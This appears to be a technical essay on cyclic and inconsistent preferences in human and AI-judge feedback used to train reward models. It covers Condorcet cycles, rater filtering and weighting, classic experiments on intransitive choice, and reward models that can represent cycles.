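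No set of scores can reproduce a Condorcet cycle, just as none can reproduce a cycle in one rater's labels. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) also proves that if no pair is tied and there is no Condorcet cycle, some set of scores ranks every pair as the majority does.

They then calculate how often such cycles occur. They assume that each rater has a strict ranking of all n responses and forms it independently of the other raters. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. With at least three raters and three responses,

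P(Condorcet cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As the number of responses grows, a cycle becomes almost certain.

A more general version gives each response a positive weight. Each rater builds a ranking from the top, choosing each response from those left with probability proportional to its weight. The same result holds if the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, but the constants depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

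With three raters and equally likely rankings, the probability of a cycle rises quickly as responses are added. The raters can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a Condorcet cycle, or 1 in 18. A larger set of n responses can be divided into separate groups of three, and cycles in separate groups are independent. The chance that no group has a cycle is therefore (17/18)^(n/3), which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

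By this argument, the chance of a cycle is at least 44 percent with 30 responses and at least 99.7 percent with 300. The actual risk is higher because the calculation leaves out overlapping triads.

The theorem is much less informative about the small sets of responses in preference data. With three raters and equally likely rankings, the chance of a Condorcet cycle is 5.6 percent for three responses and between 11 and 22 percent for four. Liu, Long and colleagues also simulated large populations with random shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 percent of these populations had a cyclic majority.

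Cycles are rarer still when raters share some opinions. If three responses have weights of 9, 3 and 1, the odds are 3 to 1 that each rater prefers the best response to the middle one, and the same that they prefer the middle one to the worst. The chance of a Condorcet cycle among three raters then falls from 5.6 to 0.8 percent. The theorem still applies with many responses because, when weights stay between fixed limits, adding responses leaves more and more of them with similar weights. The theorem is therefore more relevant to the huge range of responses a model could write than to the four in a dataset.

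### Whether reward models follow the majority

A reward model can contradict the majority even without a Condorcet cycle. In another example from Liu, Long and colleagues, two raters rank the responses A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two. But Bradley-Terry training depends on each response's total number of wins. A has seven wins (five against B and two against C), and C has six. The fitted model therefore gives A a 58 percent chance of beating C, although 40 percent of the raters preferred A to C.

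Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reply that training does follow majority preferences under conditions common in practice. If every pair of n responses has exactly one label, a response that beats all the others has n − 1 wins, more than any other response can have, so it gets the highest score. If the labels form a complete ranking, the scores follow it. They argue that one label per pair is realistic, since labeling every pair twice would double the cost.

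If several raters have judged each pair, the developer can get the same guarantee by replacing each pair's labels with the majority label before training. In the five-rater example, C then has two wins, A has one and B has none, so C ranks first.

When each pair has only one label, though, that label counts as the majority. The guarantee applies to the labels in the dataset, which may not match what most raters think. Suppose the developer picks one of the five raters at random for each pair. A then beats both other responses 40 percent of the time, C does so 36 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24 percent of the time. A therefore comes first more often than C, even though two raters favour A and three favour C. If the developer instead picks one rater at random for the whole prompt, C comes first 60 percent of the time.

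The guarantee also assumes that each response's score can be set independently, but actual reward models calculate scores from the text with shared weights. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) discusses linear reward functions, which add up weighted features of a response. With these, Bradley-Terry training can fail to match the majority even when some linear function would match it on every pair. It can even rank one response below another that every rater considers worse. Xiao and colleagues note that, for linear functions, taking majority votes before training fixes the first problem but not the second.

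A majority label also doesn't record how close the vote was. A pair on which raters split three to two gets the same label as a unanimous one, so if the same 10 percent of raters are outvoted on every pair, the reward model is trained on none of their preferences.

### What removing inconsistent raters does

Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effects of removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. They took a high ratio as a sign that the rater had no stable view on the theme.

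Removing the raters with high ratios changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The remaining verdicts were stricter because most of the removed raters were lenient. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with a rater's average score.

The 18.6 percent figure may overstate the effect of this filter. In the simulation behind it, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. The verdict differed from that of the full pool for 17 prompts when the five came from the consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, the 18.6 percent comes from adding the two counts, and keeping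 only the consistent half changed about 11 percent of verdicts. Removing half of the raters at random would show how many verdicts change because the pool is smaller.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because it counts any variation within a theme as inconsistency. Suppose half of the prompts about privacy are dangerous and half are innocent. A rater who scores them all at 90 has a ratio of zero, while a rater who gives 90 to the dangerous ones and 10 to the innocent ones has a much higher ratio but may well be more careful. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

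Repeated items give better evidence of unreliable ratings, because very different scores for the same or nearly the same item are hard to defend as considered opinions. In PRISM, another dataset of human ratings, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues identified pairs of prompts with essentially the same request, and raters' scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases.

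Age, education, income, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent raters were. Removing inconsistent raters would therefore probably not remove any particular demographic group, but it could still remove a point of view. A developer who checked only the demographic balance of the remaining raters would not notice that the lenient ones had been removed. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

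### Minorities that look like noise

Filtering raters by how often they agree with the majority is riskier because it can remove consistent raters with an unpopular view before it removes raters who guess. If 90 percent of raters hold one ranking and 10 percent hold the reverse, a rater who guesses agrees with the majority on about half of the pairs, while a rater in the minority agrees on none.

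Deleting labels that cause cycles has a similar effect, even if the developer never looks at who gave them. The earlier calculation for four responses and a 10 percent error rate also applies to a 10 percent minority who rank the responses in reverse order. Deleting one label from every prompt with a cycle would remove about 23 percent of the minority's labels but about 2 percent of the majority's.

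Filtering out the minority's labels corrects the data if the raters are checking arithmetic, where the minority is wrong however consistent it is, but it removes an opinion if they are judging tone or politics. Micha likewise distinguishes treating labels as noisy estimates of a shared truth from treating them as legitimate differences in values.

### Weighting raters or modelling groups

Instead of removing raters, a developer can give less weight to the unreliable ones. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate each rater's reliability, infer a true label for each pair, and give more weight in training to pairs on which raters agree. They report better results on alignment benchmarks than widely used methods achieve.

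In the simplest model of this kind, each pair has one true answer and each rater gives it with a fixed probability p. A rater's label then changes the log-odds of the answer the rater chose by ln(p/(1 − p)). This change is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90 percent of the time and zero for one who guesses. For a rater who is right 10 percent of the time it is −2.2, so the label counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

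This works well if the rater has misread the scale and is choosing the worse response each time. But a minority that consistently disagrees with the majority produces the same pattern, and the model would count its votes in favour of the majority's ranking. If the two camps are equal in size, the model fits the data equally well whichever camp it treats as reliable. Giving less weight to pairs without a consensus, as Huang and colleagues do, is safer here because it favours neither camp, though the trained model also learns less about contested questions.

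The developer can instead fit a separate set of scores for each group of raters. In the two-camp example, two sets of scores explain every label. The developer can find the camps from the labels alone, as long as each label records which rater gave it. Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, and anyone who prefers B to A also prefers C to B. If raters were guessing at random, their labels would fit this pattern only half of the time. Two labels per rater are enough to reveal the camps if there are enough raters.

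Fitting separate scores for each group takes more data, because each group supplies only some of the labels, and small groups are hard to distinguish from chance patterns. The developer also has to decide which group's scores to use for each user. Combining the groups by majority vote can bring cycles back, as it would if three groups had the same rankings as Condorcet's three raters.

The language model could also vary its answers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that if 60 percent of raters prefer one of two responses, the model should give that response 60 percent of the time. They show that standard training can achieve this when the pooled preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model, but that it does not treat subgroups fairly in general.

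It is still unclear how much users lose when a developer trains on a single set of scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, argue that standard methods may fail to satisfy users with different preferences, even on average. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reach a more favourable conclusion for a version of training that clips extreme rewards.

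Some apparent groups of raters may differ only in how they interpret the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater can be perfectly consistent, so repeating items won't reveal the misunderstanding. Writing clearer instructions would take less work than modelling two groups.

A developer deciding whether to weight raters or group them should estimate each rater's reliability from their repeated answers to the same question, not from their agreement with other raters. Raters who often change their answers should get less weight, but consistently giving an unpopular answer is not enough reason to reduce a rater's weight. On factual questions, the developer can check who is right.

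## Stable cycles in one rater's preferences

A single rater who gives the same answers every time can still produce a cycle. If the rater always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, none of the three labels is a mistake, and deleting one discards a real preference. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cycles their method breaks may be genuine.

### How a sensible rule leads to a cycle

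Suppose a rater values both completeness and brevity. Response A makes two of the points a good answer should include, B makes three and C makes four, and each extra point adds length. The rater picks the more complete answer if it makes at least two more points than the other, and otherwise picks the shorter one. The rater therefore prefers A to B and B to C for brevity, but C to A for completeness. The rater applies the same rule to every pair, so they would give the same cyclic labels next week.

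A rater's attention can also shift from pair to pair. If A and B differ most obviously in accuracy, B and C in length, and C and A in tone, the rater may judge each pair on that difference alone.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described the threshold rule and designed an experiment based on it. Participants chose between five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. They saw the prizes as numbers but the chances only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most likely to form cycles, and had them compare every pair 20 times over five weeks.

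Six of the eight students made majority choices that formed cycles. One student chose the larger prize in 75 to 85 percent of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 percent of the time. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the expected cyclic pattern with these gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the differences in probability.

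In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Among the 15 students whom Tversky selected, 31 percent of triads were circular, compared with the 20 percent expected from noisy but transitive preferences. None of the students had noticed the cycles. On seeing them, one said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but after hearing the threshold rule called it "a reasonable way to make choices". A rater alerted to a cycle may likewise disown labels that they would defend after more thought.

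Tversky also proved that such cycles can occur without a sharp threshold. Suppose a rater compares two options quality by quality and adds up the advantages. With three or more qualities, the preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage counts in proportion to its size. Tversky argued that people are more likely to compare this way when they see the options side by side on each quality, and more likely to form an overall score when they see one option at a time. Showing two responses side by side, as is usual when collecting preference labels, may therefore encourage cycles that separate ratings would not produce.

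### An inconsistent matrix can be accurate

Carpitella, Kratochvíl and Pištěk (2024), in *Multi-criteria decision making beyond consistency*, argue that a pairwise comparison matrix can be inconsistent and still valid. Their example has three independent investments:

- D returns 9 percent with probability 1/3, and otherwise nothing.
- E loses 1 percent with probability 1/3, and otherwise returns 5 percent.
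- F always returns 3 percent.

A fund manager prefers whichever of two investments is more likely to give the higher return. Investment D beats E with probability 5/9, E beats F with probability 2/3, and F beats D with probability 2/3, so the manager's preferences form a cycle. Intransitive dice work the same way, with each die usually beating the next and the last usually beating the first.

The manager hasn't misjudged any of the investments, so a correction would make the matrix less accurate. The cycle comes from the manager's goal, which counts wins and ignores their size. F beats D twice as often as it loses, but it wins by three points and loses by six. All three investments return 3 percent on average, so a manager who cared about average returns would be indifferent among them. A developer who discards the strengths of preferences also ignores the size of wins.

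Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tested people on lotteries built on this idea and found that cycles could be the most common pattern. But people did not always choose the option more likely to win. In a reanalysis of the same data reported in Birnbaum (2021), *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, about 11 percent of preference patterns formed the cycle that rule predicts, and 18 percent formed the opposite cycle.

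### Noise, changing opinions and real cycles

Birnbaum's own experiment shows how repetition can separate the possible causes of a cycle. It used the same type of lottery and asked 22 people each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. The analysis assumes that people keep the same preferences within a short session but sometimes answer wrongly by accident. If the chance of an accidental answer is e, two answers to the same question in one session will disagree with probability

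2e(1 − e).

If a rater's repeated answers disagree 18 percent of the time, that implies an error rate of 10 percent. If the answers agree within sessions but differ between them, the rater has probably changed their mind. A cycle that appears both times in a session is more likely to be real than one that appears only once.

Seven of the 22 people showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time, and 14 showed evidence of changing preferences. For 21 of the 22, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart, as they would if preferences changed gradually.

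The table shows how much repetition helps if every answer has a 10 percent chance of error. It compares a rater whose true preferences rank three responses with a rater whose true preferences are cyclic. The last column assumes one triad in a hundred is truly cyclic.

| Times the rater compares all three pairs | Same cycle every time, true ranking | Same cycle every time, true cycle | Share of such cycles that are real |
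|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 73.0% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 53.1% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 38.7% | 88% |

A single cycle is weak evidence of a cyclic preference, but the evidence is strong if the rater produces the same cycle three times. Tversky recommended repeating a few well-chosen comparisons many times rather than many comparisons a few times. He mixed in unrelated gambles so that people would not remember their earlier answers.

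### What choice percentages can prove

A developer may know only how often a rater chose each response. If P(A over B) is the probability that the rater picks A over B, then weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least one half whenever P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half.

A rater can break this rule without ever having a cyclic preference. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses the nearest of three meeting places. Each day, her choices follow a ranking by distance. Over the week, though, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, which is the same arithmetic as in a Condorcet cycle.

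The triangle inequality allows for such changes. It requires that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Suppose a ranking scores 1 if A is above B, 1 if B is above C, and −1 if A is above C. If the first two statements are true, the third must be true as well, so the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If at most one of the first two is true, the total still can't exceed 1. A rater who switches between rankings produces an average of these totals, which can't exceed 1 either. The same limit must hold if A, B and C are swapped.

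The table applies the inequality to a cycle in which the rater has the same probability of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

| Probability of each preference | Left side of the inequality | Could the rater be switching between rankings? | Smallest share of the time with cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | yes | 0% |
| 67% | 1.0 | yes, just | 0% |
| 80% | 1.4 | no | 40% |
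| 100% | 2.0 | no | 100% |

If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A 60 percent of the time each, the rater could be using the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B in equal shares 80 percent of the time, and their reverses in equal shares the rest of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce the cycle if each percentage is 80. Random errors can't explain the 80 percent cycle either if the rater errs less than half the time on each pair, because such errors only pull the percentages towards 50.

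Errors can still break the inequality when there is no majority cycle. In Birnbaum's example, a rater always ranks the responses A, B, C but errs 10 percent of the time on A against B and on B against C, and 30 percent of the time on A against C. The left side is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

Passing the test doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, describes a person who answers the three questions 100 times, giving one cycle 66 times and the reverse cycle 34 times. Every set of answers is cyclic, but the person still passes because the left side is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98. A developer should therefore record which labels came from the same round of questions, to preserve the full pattern of answers as well as the percentages.

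### The dispute over Tversky's evidence

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's gambling data. Six of the eight students violated it, but only one violation was statistically significant. The student described earlier, who chose the first gamble over the third 70 percent of the time, the third over the fifth 60 percent, and the first over the fifth 15 percent, shows why. The first two rates minus the third come to 1.15, which is 0.15 above the limit of 1. With 20 comparisons per pair, that excess amounts to only three choices.

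Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 people, without screening out those who seemed consistent, and with three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 tests were significant, fewer than the 2.7 false alarms expected at the 5 percent level. They concluded that the evidence for intransitive preferences was weak. However, both significant results came from the same person, each at the 1 percent level. If the two tests were independent, the chance of this among 18 transitive people would be about 0.2 percent, so this person's results are hard to dismiss.

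Birnbaum agreed in the 2011 reply that the existing evidence against transitivity was unimpressive, but objected to the test because it uses only percentages and assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent. That assumption is false if the person's preferences last for a whole session. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answered that Birnbaum's tests of independence had unknown false-alarm rates and that the tests' results did not replicate within the same person.

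Later work makes it harder to attribute every cycle to noise or changing opinions. The evidence includes the seven people in Birnbaum's 2021 experiment. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* adds to it by combining choices with response times, which help to distinguish a clear preference from a near-tie. It finds that a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity in two datasets are genuine. But researchers often choose the options in these experiments because they are likely to produce cycles, so the results don't show how often a careful rater would have cyclic preferences among ordinary responses to a prompt.

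### Repeating a question to an AI judge

These tests need verdicts that vary between repeats, and an AI judge's verdicts may not vary. A judge set to give its most probable verdict will usually give the same verdict each time it sees the same prompt, so 20 repeats contain no more information than one. If its verdicts form a cycle, each preference in the cycle appears in 100 percent of repeats, and the triangle inequality fails by the widest possible margin, even if the judge was almost undecided about all three pairs.

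Sampling the verdicts at random adds variation, but it only estimates the judge's probabilities under that exact prompt, so a quirk of the prompt affects every repeat. For example, if a judge always picks the first response it sees, a fixed order of presentation can produce the same cycle every time, and swapping the responses in each pair reverses the cycle.

The developer therefore has to vary the prompt. Different wordings of the instructions can stand in for Birnbaum's sessions, and the two orders of presentation for the repeats within a session. The second substitution is inexact because swapping the order mostly exposes a bias rather than random error. Asking about one quality at a time, such as accuracy, brevity or tone, helps show where a cycle comes from.

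| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Verdicts change when the responses swap places | order bias, or no clear preference |
| Verdicts agree in both orders but change with the wording | the judge's standard depends on the instructions |
| The cycle survives every order and wording, but each quality alone gives a ranking | the judge combines the qualities differently in different pairs |
| The cycle remains when the judge considers only one quality | a persistent error, or a quality that the instructions define too loosely |

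A developer can limit this check to triads that have already shown a cycle. With five wordings and both orders, each triad takes 30 queries. If 50 of 1,000 prompts have one circular triad each, the check takes 1,500 queries, compared with at least 6,000 for the original comparisons of four responses per prompt. The original verdicts on these triads shouldn't count as evidence, because the developer chose the triads for their cycles.

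### Models that can represent a cycle

If a cycle survives these checks, a developer can keep the labels and change the model. The general preference model, which learned Zhang and colleagues' cyclic datasets perfectly, describes each response with a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single score. In its simplest form, a response has two numbers, which place it at a point on a plane. The model computes

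score(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, and P(A over B) = σ(score(A, B)).

Swapping A and B changes only the sign of the score, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The score equals the distance of A from the centre, times the distance of B, times the sine of the angle from A to B. If A, B and C lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If all three are at a distance of 2 from the centre, each of these wins has a probability of 97 percent, where a Bradley-Terry model would give 50 percent.

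Two numbers per response can't represent the running example, in which A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D. If all three beat D, they must lie within the same half of the circle as seen from D. Their angles within that half put them in a definite order, so they can't form a cycle. Four numbers per response give two planes, so one can represent the cycle and the other D's losses.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves this limit for the mirror case, in which one response beats everything in the cycle. It also states that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle can't be represented together with such a winner. The proof of that stronger claim is less convincing because it fixes the positions of the responses in the cycle. With four or more dimensions, the same cycle fits in a single plane, which leaves another plane free for the winner. The argument shows that training might settle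 on an arrangement with no room for the winner, but it doesn't rule out a better arrangement.

The paper's own model gives each response an ordinary score as well as a vector:

score(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part(A, B).

HodgeRank makes a similar split for a finished set of comparisons, while this model learns to predict both parts from the text. The cyclic part is bounded, so a large enough difference in r always decides the comparison. In the running example, r can rank D last while the vectors represent the cycle.

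The two parts don't separate completely in practice. For the cyclic part to contain no ranking information, the vectors must average to zero. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), although each vector had a length of only 1. A developer therefore can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how cyclic the raters' preferences are.

### What the tests of these models show

To test the model, the researchers used UltraFeedback's ratings of three separate qualities to build cycles of three responses, as Zhang and colleagues had done. They then added a fourth response that beat the others on all three qualities.

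Accuracy rose from about 50 to 75 percent as the models learned to recognise the best response, then towards 100 percent as they learned the cycle. A model that gets the three comparisons with the best response right and guesses the other three would average 75 percent. The combined model finished the 75 percent stage faster than a general preference model with four numbers per response, and reached a higher final accuracy. A general preference model with two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle.

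As with Zhang and colleagues' datasets, the researchers chose which quality decided each pair, so the test doesn't show how common natural cycles are.

The evidence from ordinary preference data is weaker. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench 2 for models trained on the same 80,000-pair dataset. For each model that uses vectors, it shows the better result from two sizes.

| Model | Based on Gemma 2B | Based on Llama 3.1 8B |
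|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Scores plus a cyclic part | 57.63% | 70.95% |

RewardBench 2's labels can't form a cycle, so a higher score there doesn't show that a model has captured cyclic preferences. The differences may also be partly noise. In the larger of the two Llama versions, removing the limit on vector length raised accuracy from 70.67 to 71.25 percent, above every result in the table. The paper emphasises the combined model's lead over Bradley-Terry on questions with several equally good answers. If that test had 102 questions, which would fit the published percentages, the lead is only one or two questions.

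### Choosing a response when none is best

A model that represents a cycle doesn't determine which response to give, because each one loses to another. One solution from game theory is to choose among them at random. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all equally strongly, a policy that gives each response a third of the time loses to any alternative at most half the time.

The shares differ when the strengths differ. For the three investments, Carpitella and colleagues calculate shares of 3/7 for D, 3/7 for E and 1/7 for F. They advise the manager to divide the money in these proportions, but the guarantee holds only if the manager picks one investment at random with these probabilities. A divided portfolio returns more than 3 percent only when D pays out, so it loses to F two thirds of the time. The corresponding policy for a language model is to vary its responses rather than blend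 them into one.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trains policies towards such a balance, but its best results don't clearly depend on the cyclic part. Its method leaves that part out of the first round of training, then gives it 29 percent of its full weight in the second round and 42 percent in the third. With the Gemma-based preference model, this method reached a win rate of 44.75 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 43 percent when both parts had full weight throughout.

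A developer who needs a single ranking can instead ask the rater to judge each quality separately. In the example, this gives two rankings without cycles: C, B, A for completeness and A, B, C for brevity. The developer then has to decide how much extra length to accept for each additional point.
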